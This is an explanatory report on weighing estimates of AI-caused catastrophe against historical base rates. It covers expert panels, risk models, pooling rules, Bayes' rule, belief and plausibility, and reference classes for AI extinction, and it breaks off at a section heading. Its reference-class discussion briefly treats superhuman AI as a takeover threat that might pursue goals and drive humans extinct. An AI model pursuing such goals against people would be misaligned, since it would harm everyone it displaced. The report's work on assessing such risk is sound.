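# How decision-makers weigh estimates of AI catastrophe against historical base rates

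## The numbers a decision-maker is given

Decisions about dangerous technology usually rely on historical records. A regulator who wants to know how often dams fail can count past failures. Advanced AI systems have almost no record of disasters to count, so regulators, AI developers and insurers also receive estimated probabilities, which they have to compare with the frequencies of older disasters.

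Suppose an official must decide whether companies that sell synthetic DNA should have to screen their customers and orders, because AI systems might help somebody start an epidemic. The official has three estimates of the yearly chance that people will cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The first, which is invented for this example, is 1%, because an analyst found one such epidemic in a hundred years of records. The other two are real. A panel of specialists puts the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI systems match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that multiplies a chain of smaller estimates gives 0.15%, or 1.0% if AI systems cross certain other skill thresholds.

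### Where each number comes from

The analyst's 1% is a base rate, which is how often, per year or per case, an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Base rates are appealing largely because outsiders can check them. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt went through London's parish death records and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone with the same records could redo the sum. Governments build policy on such figures. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that in the 1960s the United States based its national flood insurance on the flood with a 1% chance of happening in any one year.

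Base rates for rare events are uncertain even where the past is a good guide. One epidemic in a hundred years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.5% a year. A count of zero is still informative, since a long run of years without an event puts an upper limit on the frequency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about biological weapons. The estimate also depends on which events and years the analyst includes in the reference class. Counting only deliberate attacks, or going back two centuries, might well have produced a figure other than 1%.

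The figures from the panel and the model are catastrophe estimates, meaning stated probabilities that AI will cause harm above a specified size by a specified date. Strictly, only the rise in each figure is attributable to AI, from 0.3% to 1.5% for the panel and from 0.15% to 1.0% for the model.

An expert panel is a group of specialists or forecasters whose probabilities an organiser collects and summarises by a set procedure. The 0.3% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and then the same risk under various assumptions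 about AI and safeguards. The 0.3% is the experts' median, the middle answer in order of size, which does not show how widely the answers varied. Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes another kind of panel, which works in several anonymous rounds, with a facilitator reporting the group's answers and reasons back to its members between rounds.

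Assuming that AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the institute's panel of experts gave a median estimate of 1.25%, which fell to 0.4% with both screening by DNA companies and protection of AI models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals). Our official is deciding only on the screening, which would probably reduce the risk by less than that.

A model-based estimate is a probability that an analyst calculates from a chain of separately estimated steps. The method owes much to nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined these into a total. The decision-maker's 0.15% figure comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and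 the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Righetti's model starts from the number of people with various levels of training. It then estimates what share of them could make a dangerous virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, and how many attempts would grow into an epidemic. The model represents AI's effect by raising some of these shares. A sixth parameter, the deaths in such an epidemic, turns the probability into expected deaths. Because every input is uncertain, Righetti repeatedly draws values for each from a range, and gets a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% a year around the 0.15% estimate.

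The chain can also consist of the premises of an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) assigns a probability to each premise of an argument that AI systems that seek power will cause a catastrophe. He acknowledges that the probabilities are subjective and the claims loosely defined.

Righetti built his model's inputs from historical cases, reference classes, interviews with experts and a forecasting survey, so the official should not treat the record, the panel and the model as independent evidence. Anyone who adds up the three numbers that way will probably count some of the evidence twice.

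### A new hazard and a new estimator

People call an estimate "novel" when the hazard is a system or technology with too short a record to have its own base rate, or when the estimate comes from a person, panel, model or AI forecaster whose accuracy on this kind of question nobody has established.

Suppose a hydrologist tries out a new computer model on a river with a century of gauge readings. Only the model is new, so the official can test it against the readings and has good reason to stay close to the recorded flood frequency until it passes.

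An AI system that can coach a beginner through laboratory work is a new hazard, and it also makes the historical record a less reliable guide. The analyst's hundred years of epidemics come from a world in which few people had the skill to make a virus, so their frequency is a guide to 2028 only to the extent that the skill is still rare. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a base rate is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced the past cases and the process that will produce the next one. They suggest that using a different set of past drivers might change an estimate of car accident risk by 20%. Freitas Groff (2023) found in *AI Reference Classes* that the choice and interpretation of reference classes could move the estimated probability of human extinction by AI before 2070 from 1 in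 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Keeping to the base rate is sound advice when an estimator is untested, but the advice is much weaker when the hazard is new. An official who follows it anyway is assuming that the new system will behave like the old cases.

Risk models are also hard to apply to AI. Jackson and colleagues observe that the method used for nuclear plants assumes engineers can list the ways a plant may fail, and that general-purpose AI in open-ended settings does not meet this assumption. They find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. A short record does not always rule out a useful model. Astronomers can estimate how often a civilisation-threatening asteroid will strike, though nobody has seen such an impact, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor, who give this example, add that it works because the system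 is purely physical.

A new hazard also makes an estimator's past record less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a forecaster with a fine record on elections would persuade no one by announcing that aliens would land within the year. They also show how little a good record reveals about rare events. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a figure below 1%, telling them apart from their scores would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Researchers can sometimes test a panel on a related question, as Parry and colleagues did with a trial of beginners' laboratory skills, but success in the laboratory is still some way from causing an epidemic. In some projects, the estimator is new as well as the hazard. Murray and colleagues have tried using language models to estimate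 AI risk, because few people know both AI and the particular danger.

### Chance and ignorance

A probability can express two kinds of uncertainty, and a single figure does not show how much of each it contains. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The player does not know which face will land up, which is chance variation, or what is on the three hidden faces, which is epistemic uncertainty (a lack of knowledge).

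The player knows that one of the die's six faces has a star and two are blank, but the other three are hidden. The evidence therefore supports a star to degree 1/6, and a star remains plausible to degree 4/6. A player who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones will put the probability of a star at 1/3, while one who gives each hidden face an even chance of a star will put it at 5/12. The arithmetic is correct in each case. The answers differ because they treat the unseen faces differently, and a few hundred rolls would settle the matter.

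Nobody can observe AI catastrophe hundreds of times, as they could rolls of a die, and it is not clear that anyone could even list all the possible outcomes. Lohn therefore holds that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. He proposes that experts state three shares that add up to one: their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, their certainty that there will not, and how much they do not know. For the die, these shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The ordinary probability of catastrophe is the first share divided by the sum of the first two.

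One group of worried forecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. A figure such as 25% can reflect very different amounts of knowledge. An expert whose shares are 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance arrives at 25%, and so does one whose shares are 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. An official ought to treat the two differently, since one good experiment might transform the second expert's view but should barely change the first's. Lohn concedes that the shares are themselves attempts to quantify what may be unknowable, so they still involve guesswork, but they show the official how much there is.

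### The same harm over the same time

An official can compare two probabilities only if both refer to the same event. The panel's 0.3% covers accidents and attacks of every kind, while Righetti's 0.15% covers only individuals and very small groups. Both could be exactly right, so the difference does not necessarily reflect a disagreement. Panels also define the event differently. Parry and colleagues counted outbreaks with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which is somewhat broader than counting by deaths alone.

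Decision-makers also need to check whether the condition attached to an estimate has been met. The panel's 1.5% applies if AI matches the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, though most of the panel had expected this only after 2030. So on the panel's own reasoning, the 0.3% estimate was already out of date when the institute published it.

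Time spans cause the largest errors, because a small yearly risk adds up. The standard conversion comes from hydrology. The chance of at least one event in n years is 1 minus the chance of none, as Ventura County Public Works' *flood stats commonly asked questions* sets out for floods. With a yearly probability p, that is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 0.3% a year over 75 years this gives 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%. For 1.5% a year it gives about 68%.

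The conversion also works from cumulative risk to annual risk. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate for the probability of human extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%. Spread over the 78 years to 2100, that is about 0.005% a year, roughly one-sixtieth of an epidemic risk of 0.3% a year, although the two figures look similar before conversion and extinction would be a far greater harm.

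The 20% holds only if the yearly risk is constant and each year is independent. Flood engineers openly assume independence, and the federal guidelines that the National Academies describe treat each year as a separate trial. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI and biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 into yearly rates. The biosecurity experts, only 14 of them, expected the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to nearly double after 2030 and decline after 2050.

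When the yearly risk is uncertain, the years are not independent, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the 0.3% stands for a 3% chance that the danger is real and strikes with a probability of 10% every year, and a 97% chance that there is no danger. The risk in the first year is still 0.3%, but over 75 years it is about 3%, rather than the 20% that the flood formula gives. Uncertainty about a constant yearly rate always lowers the long-run figure in this way, so an official who applies the flood formula to a panel's median will tend to get too high a number.

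### How much weight

Once the numbers are comparable, the official has to decide how much each should influence the final judgement. That share of influence is the number's weight, which ranges from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). The rest of this report considers two questions about these weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor would give probabilities of extinction by AI almost no weight in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify these figures. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies with the example of an agency head whose scientists report a grave danger they cannot quantify, and argues that the lack of a precise figure is no reason to do nothing. He thinks forecasters can estimate the probability of each part of an AI disaster from precedents, such as machines that outdo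 people at narrow tasks and species that drive others to extinction, and then multiply the results. This helps only if the estimates of the parts are better founded than an estimate of the whole, and the two sides seem to disagree about whether they are. The probability of an epidemic is easier to estimate than that of extinction because there is a record of past epidemics.

People can disagree about whether the same estimate is optimistic. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of the risk, say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic.

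## Rules for combining a base rate with a new estimate

Suppose the record of comparable technologies suggests a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe next year, and a newly formed panel estimates 10%. An official has to combine the two estimates to decide whether to adopt a safety measure that would cost $1 billion and halve the risk. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the measure saves p/2 × $1 trillion on average, which is more than it costs whenever p is above 0.2%. The official should reject the measure if the record is the only evidence used, but if the panel's estimate is used instead, the measure would save fifty times its cost on average.

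Statisticians have several formulas for combining, or pooling, probabilities. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) surveys the main ones and concludes that none suits every situation. Each formula relies on an assumption about the new source, and the result depends heavily on that assumption when the source has no track record.

### Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule the panel's report is a piece of evidence, much like a medical test result. The official starts from the base rate, written as odds, and multiplies:

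new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the panel would report 10% if a catastrophe were coming, divided by the probability that it would report 10% if none were. If the official thinks such a report is 20 times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, the odds become 20 to 999, or about 2%. If the panel reports 10% every year, whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at the base rate. Adopting the 10% outright means assuming a ratio of 111. A ratio slightly above 2 is enough to pass the 0.2% threshold.

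*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a version of Bayes' rule for several experts, in which the decision-maker multiplies a starting probability by the likelihood of the experts' opinions. For a weather forecaster, that likelihood can be estimated by counting how often rain followed each forecast. A new panel on catastrophes has no such record, so the decision-maker has to guess the likelihood, and the guess largely determines the resulting probability.

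The ratio also depends on what the panel already knew. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish opinions based on shared information from those based on private information. Suppose the panel started from the 0.1% base rate and moved to 10% because of laboratory results the official has not seen. Its private evidence then has a ratio of 111, and an official who trusts the panel's reading of that evidence should adopt the 10%.

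If the panel ignored the record and started from even odds, then moving from 50% to 10% means that its evidence counted against a catastrophe, with a ratio of 1/9. Multiplying the base rate's odds of 1/999 by 1/9 gives a probability of about 0.011%, which is lower than both the base rate and the panel's 10%. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling and recommend it for people whose information does not overlap. In their example, if several climate experts with separate evidence all arrive at 90%, the group's estimate should be above 90%, and if they all arrive at 10%, it should be below 10%.

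The panel's estimate of 10% can therefore justify a final figure of either 10% or 0.011%. Before calculating anything, the official should ask the panel whether its estimate already takes the historical record into account.

### The actuaries' credibility weight

Insurers face a similar problem with a new client, who has a short record of claims, when there is a long record for clients of the same type. Actuaries blend the two records:

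estimate = Z × (client's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (base rate), where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of the new client, usually years, and k is the number at which the client's own record gets half the weight. To find k, actuaries divide the typical variance from year to year within one client's record by the variance between the true rates of different clients. So k is small when clients differ greatly from one another, and large when a client's results vary greatly from year to year, which keeps the insurer close to the base rate for a long time.

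An official could apply the formula to a new panel by letting n be the number of its past forecasts on similar questions with known outcomes. This is only an analogy, because a forecast is an opinion about a hazard, while a year of claims is an observation of it. With k = 90, a panel with ten such forecasts gets a weight of 10/100, or 0.1, and the combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%. A panel with none gets zero weight, so the combined estimate stays at 0.1% and the official rejects the measure.

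That may be reasonable caution towards a new estimator, but it is harder to defend when the hazard is new. Here n counts years of experience with the AI system itself, and k should be small because the system may differ greatly from older technologies. A small k gives the first few years of experience a lot of weight. But while n is zero, Z is zero for any value of k, and the formula returns the frequency for older technologies no matter what the new system can do.

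### Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

The actuaries' formula is one way of choosing a weight for a linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities:

p = w × (new estimate) + (1 − w) × (base rate)

The official gets 5.05% with equal weights and 1.09% with a weight of 0.1 on the panel. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) describes several ways to set the weights. One uses the experts' past performance, which a new panel lacks. Another gives each expert less weight the further their opinion is from the one that differs most from it. Under this method, a single outlier can greatly reduce the weight of a majority who agree and are right.

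A linear pool is exactly right if one of the two numbers is correct, the other is worthless, and w is the chance that the new one is correct. The alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds:

log[p/(1 − p)] = w × log[e/(1 − e)] + (1 − w) × log[b/(1 − b)]

where e is the new estimate and b the base rate. Equal weights now give 1.04%, and a weight of 0.1 on the panel gives 0.16%. Statisticians call this logarithmic or geometric pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence. Its example combines 0.1% with 50%, which comes to about 3%, where a linear pool would give 25%.

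| Weight on the panel | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.199% | 0.105% |
| 0.1 | 1.09% | 0.16% |
| 0.2 | 2.08% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.05% | 1.04% |

If the official gives the base rate and the panel's estimate equal weight, both formulas put the risk above the 0.2% threshold, so the official should buy the measure under either one. If the panel's weight is 0.1, the decision depends on the formula. The measure saves $5.45 billion on average if the official averages probabilities, but only $0.8 billion, less than it costs, if the official averages log odds. The risk reaches the threshold when the panel's weight is just over 0.01 with averaged probabilities, or about 0.15 with averaged log odds.

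A weight of 0.1 has a different effect in each formula. In terms of Bayes' rule, giving the panel that weight in a linear pool means treating its report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, compared with 1.6 in the log-odds pool. An instruction to "give the panel a weight of 0.1" is therefore incomplete without the formula.

Each formula has a technical fault. With averaged probabilities, the result depends on whether an official applies new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose a precursor event occurs (a smaller failure of the kind that could precede a catastrophe), and it is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. An official who revises both numbers by Bayes' rule and then averages the probabilities equally gets 27%, while one who averages first gets 35%. Averaging log odds gives 9.5% in either order. Dietrich and List call this independence from order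 external Bayesianity, and they point out that without it somebody could influence the result by choosing when to release information.

The fault in averaging log odds is that the result can change when the official divides the catastrophe into kinds. Suppose the record gives accidents and attacks 0.05% each, while the panel gives accidents 1% and attacks 9%. Pooling the three outcomes (accident, attack or neither) at equal weights and adding the first two gives 0.93%, but pooling catastrophe as a single event gives 1.04%. A linear pool gives 5.05% both ways. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no mathematical formula avoids both faults, though strictly, adopting a single source and ignoring the rest does. The same paper cites statisticians who think such faults matter little, because a pooled probability is not any one person's belief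 and need not behave like one.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that averaging log odds is typically more accurate than averaging probabilities on real data, citing Satopää and colleagues (2014). It suggests this may be because averaging log odds gives more influence to an expert who is confident that something will not happen. It also notes that plain averages of probabilities are often more accurate than more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the noise in past data. Testing accuracy requires questions with known outcomes, so these results provide little evidence about catastrophes that have never happened.

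*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities instead. Its example is a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, with no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%.

The disagreement over whether to average log odds or probabilities is partly about what the numbers represent. Averaging log odds seems better suited to two readings of much the same evidence that are each partly right, which is also the case where Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling. Averaging probabilities suits an official who thinks the historical record either still applies or no longer does. For a new hazard, this either-or view often seems closer to the truth. The record's 0.1% strongly lowers the log-odds average because it is so near zero, and that influence is justified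 only if the new system resembles the old ones.

The official can change the weight over time under either formula. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) treats the weights in a log-odds pool as measures of each source's reliability, which the official can revise as new data arrive. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss keeping the range of opinions instead of combining them into one number. Here the range would be 0.1% to 10%. This represents the opinions accurately, but it doesn't settle the decision because the range includes the 0.2% threshold.

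### How the size of the loss changes the threshold

The general formula for the threshold is:

threshold = cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × loss)

If the measure cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold would be 20%, and even the panel's figure would not justify it. If the cost stayed at $1 billion but the loss were a thousand times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.0002%, and the historical record alone would justify the measure.

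Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, make such a calculation for the United States. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe with at least 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. This reduction is worth $646 billion if each life is valued at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and the total is discounted at 7% a year for ten years. At a cost of $400 billion, the measures would break even if they lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

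Shulman and Thornley admit that their figures for AI are the most speculative, but argue that it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is also their own judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. An official who doubts estimates of the risk will probably doubt this estimate of the reduction too.

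They can justify their pandemic measures without any new estimate of the risk. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost. When the base rate alone is enough to justify a measure, an official does not have to decide how much weight to give a more alarming estimate.

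The threshold can be extremely low for extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who acts for humanity as a whole. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI, and might give up the most advanced AI altogether if no spending could eliminate the risk. This result reverses only if the benefit people get from wealth can grow without limit, so that enormous riches can outweigh extinction.

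Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies the same idea to public debate, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, and courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it. He criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, because he thinks the editors could not have been certain enough to give that advice.

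Price suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that threatens the species. He puts that rate at roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, but it is not obvious what should count as one flight for an AI system. His "big bang, low bar" principle also concerns whether to take a risk seriously, and a low bar for taking it seriously does not justify every expensive response. The principle leaves out the cost of the measure, which the threshold formula includes.

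A well-known objection is Pascal's mugging, named after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. No matter how improbable the promise is, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. The corresponding objection to Price's principle is that anyone could use it to block any technology by claiming that the technology might cause a large enough disaster.

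Price accepts this as a reasonable point. He says a practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the objection does not apply to AI at present because the probabilities they give are far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities deserve some weight. Narayanan and Kapoor would give them almost none in public policy, and would not agree that anyone has shown the risk of extinction to be far from tiny. Relying on expertise does at least exclude the mugger, who has no evidence and can change the size of the threat at will.

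### When the argument itself may be wrong

With so low a threshold, the official may need strong assurance that a risk is minute. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such assurance is hard to give. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability that the official needs is:

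P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Replacing the one in a billion with zero would barely change the answer. The product P(X|not A) P(not A) is a floor, and the report cannot get below it by producing a smaller number.

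The one-in-a-thousand estimate for the chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so serious errors must be more common than that. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and transcription.

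For a more careful estimate of P(A), Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its background theory, the model built on the theory, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, if the theory is adequate) × P(calculations)

A 1% chance of failure in each leaves a chance of about 3% that something is wrong.

Suppose an AI developer claims that the probability of catastrophe is one in 10 million. The official thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and in that case would use the 0.1% base rate. The combined probability is about 0.001%, a hundred times the developer's figure. For a $1 trillion loss, this is still far below the 0.2% threshold. But if the loss were $1,000 trillion, which is less than half the value of 330 million American lives at $7 million each, the threshold would be 0.0002%. The official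 would then reject the $1 billion measure using the developer's figure but buy it using the combined probability.

Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability as raise it. They reply that when the stated figure is extremely low, practically any alternative is higher. The second is that no argument is certain, so no amount of work could satisfy the official. They reply that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments are flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

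The height of the floor depends on what the official should believe if the argument fails. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives one candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion. If the model is flawed, the reader should move back towards 50%, their starting point. In a lottery with a billion players, the starting point for any particular player is already a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, so doubt about the argument does not raise it. In our example the starting point is the base rate, so people who disagree about the right reference class will also disagree about the floor.

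Ord and colleagues' formula is a linear pool that weights the estimate by the chance that its argument is sound, so it lowers high estimates as well as raising low ones. If the panel's argument has a 0.1 chance of being sound and the fallback is the base rate, the result is again 1.09%, about a ninth of the panel's figure. Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and mention a change from 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the argument is almost certainly sound, which is not the case here.

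Averaging log odds provides no such floor. A low enough estimate can pull the average arbitrarily close to zero, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the average zero at any positive weight. For this reason, Dietrich and List exclude probabilities of zero when they define geometric pooling. The same problem is a good reason not to include a developer's assurance of negligible risk in the average.

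### Belief and Plausibility

All these rules use single probabilities. Lohn proposes that experts instead state three shares: how much they know in favour of a catastrophe, how much they know against it, and how much they do not know. Lohn also gives rules for combining these shares. Belief is the share in favour. Plausibility is 1 minus the share against, so it includes everything the evidence has not ruled out. Ignorance, the share experts do not know, is plausibility minus belief.

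He illustrates the idea with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony supports Mustard's guilt to degree 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The combined result depends first on what the other 85% and 80% mean. If both experts are certain about the remainder, it counts as evidence against catastrophe. Their agreement on catastrophe is then 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's counts against it.

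Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, dividing 0.03 by 0.71 to get 0.042. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042, since no ignorance remains. The result is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the experts' estimates as independent, strong evidence against catastrophe. An official who started from even odds and used Bayes' rule to multiply in both experts' odds would get the same number.

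Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. If the experts disagree because each knows only part of the subject, it may be the better rule.

The 85% and 80% could instead represent what the experts do not know, in which case neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. Combined Belief is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and Plausibility is 1. Estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore give a combined Belief of 0.042, 0.03 or 0.32, and an official who asked the experts only for probabilities could not tell which was appropriate.

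The choice between the two rules matters less when the experts admit to much ignorance. If the analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable and counts the rest as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.078 and a Plausibility of 0.58, and Yager's gives 0.076 and 0.59. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles and disagree about them, Lohn recommends a version of log-odds pooling, which gives a Belief of 0.052.

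The official can apply this to the 0.1% record and the 10% panel. If the record is fully reliable and the panel's reliability is 0.1, Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.09% and a Plausibility of 1.1%, on either side of the 0.2% threshold. Doubts about the panel keep the answer close to the base rate. If the official also doubts that the record applies to a new kind of system, and gives it a reliability of 0.5, Belief rises to 0.55% and Plausibility to 46%. Both are now above the threshold, so doubts about whether the record applies can justify buying the measure.

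Lohn calls it an important shortcoming of the method that several rules exist and give different answers. He also says some cases lead to paradoxes. In a famous one from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

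It is also unclear whether Belief and Plausibility would be more accurate than ordinary probabilities. Analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities, but it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than to judge the expert's claim directly. Lohn hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to settle the question, and says his main aim is to communicate risk better.

Belief and Plausibility are not always the lowest and highest values that the probability could have, especially when the sources conflict. Lohn cites a 1990 paper for this warning by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whom Lohn describes as a frequent critic of the approach. The two experts at 15% and 20%, for example, have a combined Belief of 0.32. An official who took that as the minimum probability would be setting the minimum above both experts' estimates. Pearl does accept that the two terms suit the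 way people ordinarily summarise what they have observed.

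## Choosing a reference class for an event without precedent

The official's example came with a base rate of 0.1%. Human extinction by AI has no past cases to count, so an analyst has to borrow a reference class from other kinds of event. The analyst could group a superhuman AI system with past dangerous inventions or with cases where a more intelligent species arrived among less intelligent ones, and the historical records of these two classes are very different.

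### Six reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries six reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at practically everything. The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070 comes from this work, but his tables cover the first fifty years after such AI appears, which matches "by 2070" only if it appears very soon. His two overall averages are about 0.03% and 4%. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and encourages readers to adjust the results by their own judgement.

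The reference class Freitas-Groff trusts most is the arrival of a species far more intelligent than the ones already there. People who worry about AI often make this comparison, and many of their arguments (for instance, that any intelligent agent will seek resources) should apply to animals too. About half of megafauna species (the largest animals) died out after humans reached them. He uses that share as a starting estimate of the chance that humans would die out after superhuman AI arrives. He also includes invasive mammals, which may not be especially clever but have abilities that the local animals have never faced. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

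He gives the next most weight to other threats to humanity's survival that have data-based estimates, such as asteroids, supernovae and engineered pathogens. He reasons that the case that AI could cause extinction is mostly argument so far, so AI belongs with the other things that people have argued could kill everyone. The estimates for these threats are very low. He thinks they are probably too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is difficult, whereas an AI system might pursue a goal. But they could also be too high, since scientists have examined these threats closely and the danger from AI is harder to demonstrate.

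Freitas-Groff gives the remaining classes much less weight. For past inventions, he went through a timeline and picked out those that an observer might have expected to cause something like extinction, and none did. For product defects, he used recalls of cars, drugs and meat. For existing AI systems, he fitted curves to the deaths in a database of AI incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths, though none of the curves passed a test of fit. He has no figure for extinction from governments and corporations, which he treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence.

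| Reference class | Extinction within fifty years, arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

In the row for existing AI systems, Freitas-Groff mistakenly gives the highest estimate as 0.104%, which is below the row's geometric mean. He seems to have copied the maximum from his ten-year table.

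### Which choices produce the spread

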